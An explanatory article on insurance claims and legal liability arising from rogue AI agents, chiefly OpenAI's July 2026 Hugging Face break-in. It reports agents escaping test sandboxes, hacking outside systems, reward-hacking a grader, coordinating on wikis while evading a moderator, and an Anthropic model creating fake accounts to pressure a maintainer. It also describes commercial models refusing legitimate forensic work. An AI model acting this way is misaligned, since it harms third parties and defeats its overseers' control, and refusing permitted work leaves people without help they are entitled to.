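# Insurance claims from rogue AI agents, and the personal liability of AI chief executives

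## What the Financial Times reported, and how liability insurance works

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by using software, accounts and the internet. Newspapers call an agent rogue when it acts outside the limits that its developer or user set. The term implies nothing about motive. In the best-known case, which became public in July 2026, an agent running on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went rogue during a security test and hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, as Jones (2026) recounts in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*. OpenAI and other developers have since disclosed more cases. Organizations that lose money because of a rogue agent may demand compensation from its developer, which may then ask its insurers to pay. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on such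 a demand, so the subject still consists largely of allegations and predictions.

### The October 2026 report

In early October 2026 the Financial Times, a British business newspaper, reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. Accounts of the article appeared on October 6 and 7. One of the first, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), is a one-paragraph report from a Chinese financial news site that relays three separate points.

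One is a forecast by insurers, who expect claims in the millions of dollars because the potential losses from runaway agents are growing. 金融界 does not mention any claims already filed or any sums already paid by insurers. The forecast had some basis. Two days earlier, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activities. The alerts are not evidence of losses, but each organization now knows whom to ask for compensation if it finds one.

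The Financial Times also reported that the incidents had led insurers and their legal advisers to study whether they would have to bear the cost of any resulting lawsuits and damages. Insurers had begun this work by late August, when Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) described them reviewing their policies. They have to study their own contracts because these rarely address such losses. Most businesses rely on some mix of general liability, cyber, technology and directors' policies, and none of these products was designed with AI in mind, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology*. Coverage of AI losses varies from policy to policy, even between insurers that sell the same type.

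In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in "silent" cover, which exists only because an ordinary policy does not mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports the figure, but also reports that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new insurance products. That objection has some force, because AIUC works in AI insurance. Still, the observation that most policies do not mention AI fits what Ropes & Gray's lawyers describe.

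Insurance executives told the newspaper that the heads of AI companies might face lawsuits over what their models do, and that insurers might then have to pay under directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it. The article named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as executives who might have to answer for their models' conduct. These are predictions that someone will sue and about which type of policy would cover the claim, and they don't establish whether Altman or Amodei would lose. Florida has sued Altman by name, as Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, but that case is about the risks of ChatGPT and the state's unproven allegation that the company concealed them, not about escaped agents.

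The Chinese account incorrectly says OpenAI "used" agents to attack Hugging Face. Jones describes an agent that went rogue during a test. The difference matters to an insurer because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended.

Part of the forecast came true within six weeks. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, accusing it of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks. But the plaintiff is a government, and the insurers in the October report were presumably thinking at least as much about lawsuits from companies with damaged systems.

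### What a policy promises

An insurance policy is a contract in which the insurer takes a premium and promises to pay for certain losses. Many companies cannot do business without one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover.

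Suppose a software firm runs an AI agent that breaks into a parcel company's servers and stops its deliveries for two days. The parcel company may have first-party cover, which is insurance for the policyholder's own losses. Its insurer would then pay for the investigation, the repairs and the lost income, whoever was at fault. The software firm needs third-party cover, which is insurance for what the policyholder owes to others. The agent itself cannot owe anything because, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* explains, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and the law attributes their acts to their owners. After paying the parcel company, its insurer may try to recover the money from the software firm through a right called subrogation, so one dispute can involve both kinds of cover.

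The policyholder bears the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the policy then pays up to its limit. A single insurer will seldom risk a very large sum on one customer, so big companies buy their cover in layers from several insurers, which brokers together call a tower. The primary insurer pays first, and each excess insurer pays only when the losses have used up the layer beneath.

Suppose the software firm has a retention of $1 million and a $50 million tower above it, made up of a primary layer of $10 million, a first excess layer of $15 million and a second of $25 million. Suppose also that legal fees count towards both the retention and the limits, as they often do in cyber and directors' policies. Three different losses would then be divided as follows.

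| Who pays | Loss of $0.6 million | Loss of $21 million | Loss of $70 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software firm, retention | $0.6 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Primary insurer | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| First excess insurer | 0 | $10 million | $15 million |
| Second excess insurer | 0 | 0 | $25 million |
| Software firm, above the tower | 0 | 0 | $19 million |

The bottom row describes a current problem for AI developers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Carrier Management (2025), which relayed the story, adds that another person said the true figure was significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses, which came mainly from copyright lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle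 those lawsuits.

An exclusion is a policy clause that rules out cover for a type of loss, however large the loss. If the software firm's policies all exclude losses from AI, its $50 million tower will pay the parcel company nothing. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to use such exclusions.

Many liability policies also contain a duty to defend, which requires the insurer to provide and pay for lawyers when someone sues the policyholder with allegations the policy might cover, even if they turn out to be false. This duty is broader than the promise to pay damages because it depends on what the plaintiff alleges, not on what the plaintiff can prove. Under directors' and officers' policies for large companies, the company or the executive often hires the lawyers instead, and the insurer pays the bills. Either way, an insurer can spend a lot of money defending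 against a weak lawsuit.

A traditional general liability policy covers injury or damage that happened during its term, even if the lawsuit arrives years later. Cyber, technology and directors' policies are usually "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims made during their term. If the agent breaks in during July 2026 and the parcel company sues in March 2027, the software firm must claim under its 2027 policy, and its insurer may have added an AI exclusion at renewal. Most claims-made policies reduce this risk by letting the policyholder report a worrying event before anyone sues, so that a later lawsuit over that event counts as a claim under the older policy. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and Jones writes that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

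Insurers and policyholders also argue over how many claims there are. Bonta counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI. Policies commonly treat claims arising from related facts as a single claim. With a retention of $1 million, a company facing 80 related lawsuits would pay the first $1 million of the total. If the lawsuits counted separately, it would pay up to $1 million on each, which might leave the insurer owing nothing.

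Insurers buy their own insurance from companies called reinsurers. A reinsurer may take a fixed share of every loss. With a 40% share, it would repay the primary insurer $4 million of the $10 million in the example. Or it may pay only when an insurer's losses from one event exceed a threshold. The software firm has no contract with the reinsurer, but the reinsurer's decisions can still affect its coverage. If the reinsurer refuses to share AI losses, the insurer may exclude them to avoid bearing them alone.

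### From an incident to a payout

Several things have to happen between an agent's break-in and an insurance payout, and news coverage tends to skip them. If the parcel company finds the intrusion, loses nothing and fixes the security flaw, there is an incident but no lawsuit. If it sues and the judge finds that the software firm took reasonable care, the firm may owe nothing. If it wins $600,000, the software firm owes that money, but the liability insurer pays nothing because the award is below the $1 million retention. The insurer pays only if the award exceeds the retention and no exclusion applies. On a $5 million award, it would then pay $4 million.

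The steps can also come out of order. The parcel company's own insurer may pay for the investigation even if nobody sues, and the software firm's insurer, if it has a duty to defend, may spend millions on a case the firm wins.

Events in 2026 illustrate each of these gaps. The breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by late August caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal, so there was little for anyone to claim. In November four nonprofit groups sued those three developers, Google and SpaceX over autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The developers could lose such a case and owe no damages, though complying with the order might be very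 expensive.

A debt also needs a legal basis. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) identifies the four that matter most to insurers, including negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and strict liability for defective products. Even when a debt is valid, the law can forbid insurers from paying it. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code, for example, bars them from covering fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair-competition or false-advertising laws. If Bonta's consumer protection claims rest on those laws and OpenAI loses, it could owe the state a large sum and have to pay any fines, penalties or restitution itself.

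### Millions in 2026, billions in 2025

The multimillion-dollar claims in the October 2026 article differ in kind from the multibillion-dollar claims in the same newspaper's November 2025 headline, *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*. The 2026 article deals with particular incidents, in which an agent breaks into an organization's systems and the organization wants to recover its losses. The larger figure reflected a fear of many losses at once.

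Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon stated that fear most clearly in the 2025 article. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kalinich thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses caused by a failure in a model or supplier that many companies share. Even the $500 million loss he considered manageable is far larger than anything in the October report.

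The reason is that insurance depends on largely independent losses, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the claims of a few, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law*. If 1,000 companies each have a 1-in-100 chance per year of a $5 million loss, the average total cost is 1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, then in about 99 years out of 100 between 3 and 18 companies have one, and the total is between $15 million and $90 million. An insurer that charges each company $60,000 collects $60 million a year and can cover the bad years with a moderate reserve.

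Now suppose that all 1,000 companies run the same AI model, which has a 1-in-100 chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The average cost is still $50 million a year. But in most years nobody claims anything, and in the year of the failure the bill is $5 billion, about 83 times the premiums. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses on many policies from one cause at the same time. No single claim in this example is larger than $5 million, so multimillion-dollar claims can add up to a multibillion-dollar catastrophe.

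The incidents of 2026 fall somewhere between the two cases. OpenAI alerted more than 100 organizations, and the unauthorized activities trace back to one developer. For OpenAI's insurers, this is one customer, and the limits of its tower cap their losses. The insurers of the affected organizations have no common cap, because each organization may hold its own cyber policy with its own limit. An insurer that sold twenty of those policies could face twenty claims from the same cause.

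## The incidents that could lead to claims

Most of the incidents that could lead to claims involve OpenAI's agents. The break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious, and it is also the best documented because both companies have published accounts of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models' hacking skills on 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a security flaw in software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the open internet. OpenAI had left out some safeguards that it builds into its commercial products, to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its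 models had solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises may have no known solution.

Those 198 exercises caused most of the trouble. On July 8, agents that were stuck got around the isolation and reached the internet. They left messages for one another on an internal software service, shared what they found and began to look for answers on other companies' systems. On July 9, one agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. A day later, another agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. From July 11 to July 13, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws they had discovered in Hugging Face's systems to break into the servers that run its live service.

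The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the right answers from simpler kinds of cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym online and believed the grader would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

OpenAI stresses that no human directed the attack, which should help it claim on any policy that excludes intended harm. But it also published some of the agents' written reasoning, in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" while it was under way. Lawyers may well argue over how much weight that remark should carry as evidence.

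The technical report that OpenAI released with its August account gives the most detailed list of what the agents reached. They ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Some agents also copied private test data into a dataset that anyone could open. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, is broadly consistent with this. The company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data, which matters to insurers because each affected customer could bring its own claim.

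Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on the company's systems on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, though. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' heavy activity knocked out the internal software service they used for messages. OpenAI fixed several flaws and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the agents got out again. It now concedes that some of these signals could, in hindsight, have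 triggered an earlier response. Anyone who sues OpenAI for negligence will probably cite these warnings first.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised a full investigation. In the same statement, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A company about to sue would not usually do this, but the comment does not give up any legal rights. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

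Hugging Face bore the first costs. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Its staff also had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but these blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran an openly available model on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The investigation would presumably have cost more without it.

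OpenAI also had costs. It hired advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, rebuilt parts of its research systems and delayed some training runs. These are first-party losses, which don't concern the victims' insurers, but they may well exceed what Hugging Face spent. Neither company gave a figure for its costs in these statements.

### Government and university websites

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its older tests and found in mid-August that one of its models had entered Australian government systems in June. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four agencies were affected. The best-known target is the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public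 and non-public files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). The incident therefore probably avoided the most expensive part of a data breach, which is notifying large numbers of people and handling their claims.

The access took place on June 18. OpenAI told Services Australia 84 days later, on September 10, roughly four weeks after finding out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by the Guardian and others, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The agency read the email on September 11 but did not alert the country's cyber intelligence agency until September 15 or ask OpenAI for details until September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese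 complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

Late notice can raise the cost of an incident. Many organizations keep detailed server logs for only a few months, so an investigator who starts in September may struggle to reconstruct what an agent did in June. The delay also makes it harder to prove which costs the agent caused.

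OpenAI apologized for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also committed money to improving cyber defenses and setting up a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a developer offering money after an incident, but OpenAI's liability insurers may not cover it because the commitment is voluntary and does not compensate anyone for a proven loss. Australian taxpayers paid for the agencies' own work.

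The University of New Mexico had a milder case. KUNM's *FRI* (2026), a local radio news bulletin of September 25, reported that an OpenAI system had tried to hack into government and university websites at least four times during the year. One target was a digital library at the university. Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026) uses the word "breach" in its headline but describes an attempt to open a restricted record. If the attempt failed, the university probably lost only the time its staff spent checking.

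For some incidents, it is not clear whose agents were involved. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website while looking for school statistics, and made one crude attempt to hack it. Other agents tried something similar at Library and Archives Canada. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, discovered both cases, and officials in the two countries found no sign of harm. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the lab considered the tactics consistent with OpenAI's earlier incidents but did not confidently attribute the cases to the company. The agents seemed to be working on a question from a public test set that Google created, which many developers could have been using. If the Education Department had lost money, it would not have known which developer to claim against.

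### Wikis and the Wikimedia Foundation

Between May and July, OpenAI's agents also used several wikis (websites that visitors can edit) as message boards. The main one was DSEWiki, a dormant German site for software developers. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents began posting there on May 24, and a human moderator cleaned up after them on June 2. In the week from June 16 they made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they started making backup copies whose names began with ZZZ.

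OpenAI confirmed the DSEWiki episode only after Reuters had reported it in early September. The company admitted that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards and accepted that it should be more open about such incidents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

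A second article by Fortune (2026) describes more affected sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, which received close to 30 edits. It also links some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log. The harm fell on people like the teacher and the German moderator, who are unlikely to have cyber insurance or to bill anyone for the damage.

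The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has stronger grounds for complaint. On October 5 it published the results of its own investigation. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents edited pages without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots, although the edits were not published. Some of these edits were "potentially malicious" attempts to fetch data from other sites through a citation tool. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking service. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate.

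The more expensive allegation concerns a partial outage in May of the Wikidata Query Service, a free tool for searching the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The agents made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, which the Wikimedia Foundation believes may have contributed to the outage. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, since Wikimedia described only a possible link. Two days after Wikimedia's statement, OpenAI told a Russian news agency that it had so far found no confirmation of a link, as RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) reports.

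Wikimedia could probably use its server logs to determine whether OpenAI's agents caused the outage, if it can separate their requests from everyone else's. The answer depends on how close the service was to its capacity in May. If the agents supplied 2% of the traffic on a day when demand was far above what the servers could handle, the outage would have happened anyway. Wikimedia would have a much better case if they supplied 40%.

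The Wikimedia Foundation also complained that its staff increasingly have to clean up after AI agents and that bots have driven up its bandwidth use. These costs come from the whole industry's bots, so the foundation would have to work out OpenAI's share before it could claim for them.

### Cases involving other developers

OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breakouts by late August, and Claims Journal knew of no reported damage from either company's cases. Two later controversies over Anthropic's models concern a false tip to police in Philadelphia and vote data in Georgia. A false tip can waste officers' time, and an innocent person named in it may have a claim for defamation or worse. This risk differs from that of a break-in because the harm comes from what the agent wrote.

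*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an October 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a July incident involving Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. During a test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute found that no harm resulted, though the maintainer presumably lost some time.

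The British test is unusual because the developer did not run the agent. Anthropic built the model, and a government institute chose the conditions. If the malicious code had spread to the project's users, each could have blamed the other. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the sandbox, so there is little doubt that the victims' claims would go to OpenAI's insurers. Most future claims will probably look more like the British test, since far more organizations use agents than build them.

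### What kinds of loss these are

Insurers sort losses by type and have no category for rogue agents. The known incidents fall into five types that cyber and liability insurers already handle.

| Kind of loss | Main examples | Who has borne it so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation and repair | Hugging Face, the Australian agencies, Wikimedia | Each organization, plus OpenAI for its own systems |
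| Lost business | No clear case | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Exposed data | Hugging Face's code and internal data, non-public Australian files | Hugging Face and the Australian government |
| False statements | The Philadelphia tip, the fake accounts in the British test | Police and a software maintainer |
| Staff time | DSEWiki, Wikimedia, the University of New Mexico | Moderators, volunteers and employees |

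The gap in the second row matters because lost income is often the largest part of the insurance claim when hackers shut down a manufacturer or a retailer, and no victim here has reported any. Hugging Face apologized for "any disruption" but did not describe an outage. Wikimedia did have an outage, but the affected service is free, so the outage mostly hurt its users. An equally long outage at a payment processor would have produced a large claim within days. Insurers shouldn't count on the same luck next time. The agents wanted test answers and statistics, which took them to websites that publish data, and many of those earn little or nothing from each visit.

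Staff time is the most common loss and the hardest to recover. Cyber policies often cover outside specialists but not the ordinary wages of employees who work on an incident, because the employer would have paid those wages anyway. Volunteers' time does not appear in the accounts at all.

This helps to explain the August statement that the breakouts had caused no reported damage. The statement was roughly right about lasting damage, but wrong if "damage" includes the cost of cleaning up. Hugging Face had announced in July that it was rebuilding servers and paying for forensic help, which an insurer would call a loss even though nobody's data was destroyed. Wikimedia's outage had also happened by August, but nobody had publicly connected it with OpenAI's agents. Wikimedia's account adds one possible case of lasting damage, although in October OpenAI had found no confirmation that its agents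 played a part.

The incidents so far are still a long way from multimillion-dollar claims, and no affected organization appears to have published a dollar figure for its losses. But the forecast that the Financial Times reported could come true without a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 organizations each spend $50,000 finding out what an agent did to them, for a total loss of $5 million. If each has a cyber policy with a $100,000 retention, their own insurers pay nothing, and all 100 have a reason to ask the developer to reimburse them. Few would go to court over $50,000, but the developer might prefer to settle all 100 requests together.

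### How many incidents there have been

News reports give very different numbers, mostly because they count different things. The California attorney general's figure of 80 is for incidents at OpenAI, while the figure of more than 100 is for organizations that OpenAI had alerted. The two are compatible, since one incident can affect several organizations. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, also involved a Modal customer and accounts on four other services.

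Greig cites outside researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had scraped, or copied data from, the websites of more than 50 public and private organizations over six months. Some of these organizations may be among the 100 that OpenAI alerted, so adding the two numbers could count them twice. Scraping a public page is much less serious than breaking into a server, and it may not give the owner any claim.

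Counts of agents are larger and less useful. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers found 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves on DSEWiki. But an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. Business Today (2026) cites a Reuters figure of around 1,200 OpenAI agents active before the Hugging Face break-in, and reports more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki in total. That is about four edits per name, so many of these "agents" were probably short test runs that left a few messages and ended.

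The number of organizations is the best rough guide to how many claims an insurer might receive, and the number of incidents affects how many retentions the policyholder has to pay. The number of agents makes almost no difference, because one agent that shuts down a hospital's computers would cost far more than 3,700 that leave notes on an abandoned wiki.

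## When an AI company owes money for what its agents did

Nobody can collect a debt from an AI agent, so a victim has to find a legal rule that makes a company pay for what the agent did. Most of the lawsuits over rogue agents are in San Francisco, so California law matters most for now. Its four main routes to compensation are negligence, product liability, public nuisance and the laws against hacking, but each has a gap that could leave a victim with nothing.

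In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent escapes during an internal test and breaks into a server at a payroll company that has never dealt with the developer. The payroll company spends $400,000 on investigators and new servers, and loses $600,000 in fees while its service is down. Its customers have to pay their staff by hand, which costs them $2 million.

### Blaming the agent

When an employee injures someone while working, the employer usually has to pay. That rule fits AI badly because it depends on the employee having done something legally wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that judges often consult, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A court would therefore look mostly at the developer's own conduct, such as how well it isolated the test and whether anyone was monitoring it.

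California does not let AI developers argue in their defense that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule comes from AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. It also applies to defendants who modified or used the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't create a right to payment. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. The developer in the example could not argue "the agent did it, not us", but it could argue that no sensible company would have expected the break-in. The payroll company would still have to prove everything the law otherwise requires.

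### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused them damage. Duty is often the easiest to show, since California's Civil Code makes people and companies generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The main exception, for purely financial losses, could matter a great deal here.

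To judge a breach, lawyers often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent. Suppose better isolation would cost $100,000 per test and reduce the chance of the $3 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The expected loss would fall by $240,000, from $300,000 to $60,000, so a developer that skips the precaution is careless. If a further measure would cost $90,000 and remove the remaining 2%, a careful developer may skip it because it would save only $60,000. If the break-in then happens, the payroll company bears its own loss.

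Real juries don't have such exact figures, so they rely on evidence about what the company knew and did. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Breaking an internal policy is not automatically negligence, but it is hard for a company to argue that a precaution its own policy required was unreasonable.

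OpenAI has publicly answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may be true, but it can hurt a defense against negligence as well as help it. American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, that an entire industry can be careless. And if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to call the Hugging Face break-in a surprise.

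The main dispute is likely to be whether the harm was foreseeable. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. OpenAI could reply that nothing like it had happened before. The plaintiff only has to show that this general kind of harm was likely enough for a careful company to guard against it, not that OpenAI foresaw the exact sequence of events. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, so the lack of precedent is a weaker defense for the July attack than it would have been for the first escape.

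OpenAI announced its role on July 21, so another developer whose agent breaks out of a similar test in 2027 can hardly say it had never heard of the danger. Companies that only use agents may face the same problem. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that as cyberattacks by agents come to look foreseeable, these companies will be more widely expected to have reasonable protections in place. But a court should expect less of a bank that uses an agent to sort invoices than of a developer that runs hacking tests with the safeguards off.

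Even when server logs trace the intrusion to the developer, causation is harder to establish if the victim also made mistakes. In the Hugging Face case, the agents used credentials that someone had left in a public dataset. California juries can assign each party a percentage of the fault, so if the payroll company had $1 million in recoverable losses and was 20% at fault, it would receive $800,000.

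Many of the known incidents don't meet the last element of negligence, which is damage. If an attempted break-in fails and costs nothing to investigate, the target can't recover money in negligence. The false murder tip that one of Anthropic's agents sent to the Philadelphia police seems to be another example. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officers never investigated the tip because the system had flagged it as spam.

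### Losses that are only financial

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Under the economic loss rule, a victim who has lost only money often cannot recover it. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses near Aliso Canyon, where a huge leak from a gas storage site had driven residents away. The businesses had lost customers but suffered no injuries or property damage, so they could not sue the gas company for negligence. The court feared that liability would otherwise have no clear limit, because almost everyone in a local economy loses something when a neighborhood empties.

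The payroll company's customers are in much the same position. The agent never touched their computers, and their $2 million loss came entirely from another company's outage. They would almost certainly recover nothing from the developer in negligence, however careless it was, though they may recover something under their contracts with the payroll company.

The payroll company is less certain to recover its own $1 million. It could argue that the agent damaged its property by altering its servers, and that the lost fees followed from the damage. Courts have disagreed about whether data count as property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a related claim, for trespass, against a former employee who had mass-emailed Intel's staff, because the emails neither damaged the company's computers nor slowed them down. An agent that runs its own code on a server and forces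 the owner to rebuild it has done considerably more than the former employee did, though one that only reads a few files may not have.

This rule may well matter more to insurers than the arguments over autonomy. It separates a hacked company's claim from the claims of everyone who depends on that company, and in the example it removes two thirds of the total loss.

### Product liability

Under product liability, a victim has to show that a company sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. In California, a design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Bystanders as well as buyers can sue, which helps a stranger whose server an agent has attacked.

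Judges have not settled whether AI is a product, a service or, when it produces text, speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses the best-known decision, from a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. A federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case and let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes similar claims in a California lawsuit by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Both cases concern what a chatbot said to a user. Breaking into a server is not speech, so an agent that does it should be easier to classify as a product.

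But product liability applies to goods that a company has put on the market, and the developer in the payroll company's case was still testing its model in-house. Hugging Face would face the same objection, since OpenAI was running an experimental system without its commercial safeguards. The economic loss rule also applies to product liability, so a victim would again have to show an injury or damage to property other than the product itself.

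Product liability will probably matter more when a business buys an agent and the agent attacks someone. In that case, the developer has clearly sold something, and the victim can argue that a safe agent would have refused to hack.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or a river. The state can ask a court to end the nuisance, and the court can make the defendant pay for ending it. A private victim can sue only for a special injury, one that differs from what the public suffers.

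A break-in at one payroll company would normally be a private matter, so California relies on a pattern of conduct. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also alleges in its complaint that a future loss of control could put any service that relies on a computer or an internet connection at risk. This theory is broad because it would treat a developer's testing program as a nuisance largely because of what might happen next.

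Courts have split over attempts to extend public nuisance law in this way. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million, mostly to remove the hazard. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of products. Bonta is suing in California, where the precedent is more favorable to plaintiffs, but he will probably still have to prove what OpenAI knew.

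### Laws against hacking

These laws seem to fit a break-in best. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue if a hacker caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and that loss can include the cost of investigating and repairing the system. California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. The payroll company could therefore claim its $400,000 without arguing about whether data are property.

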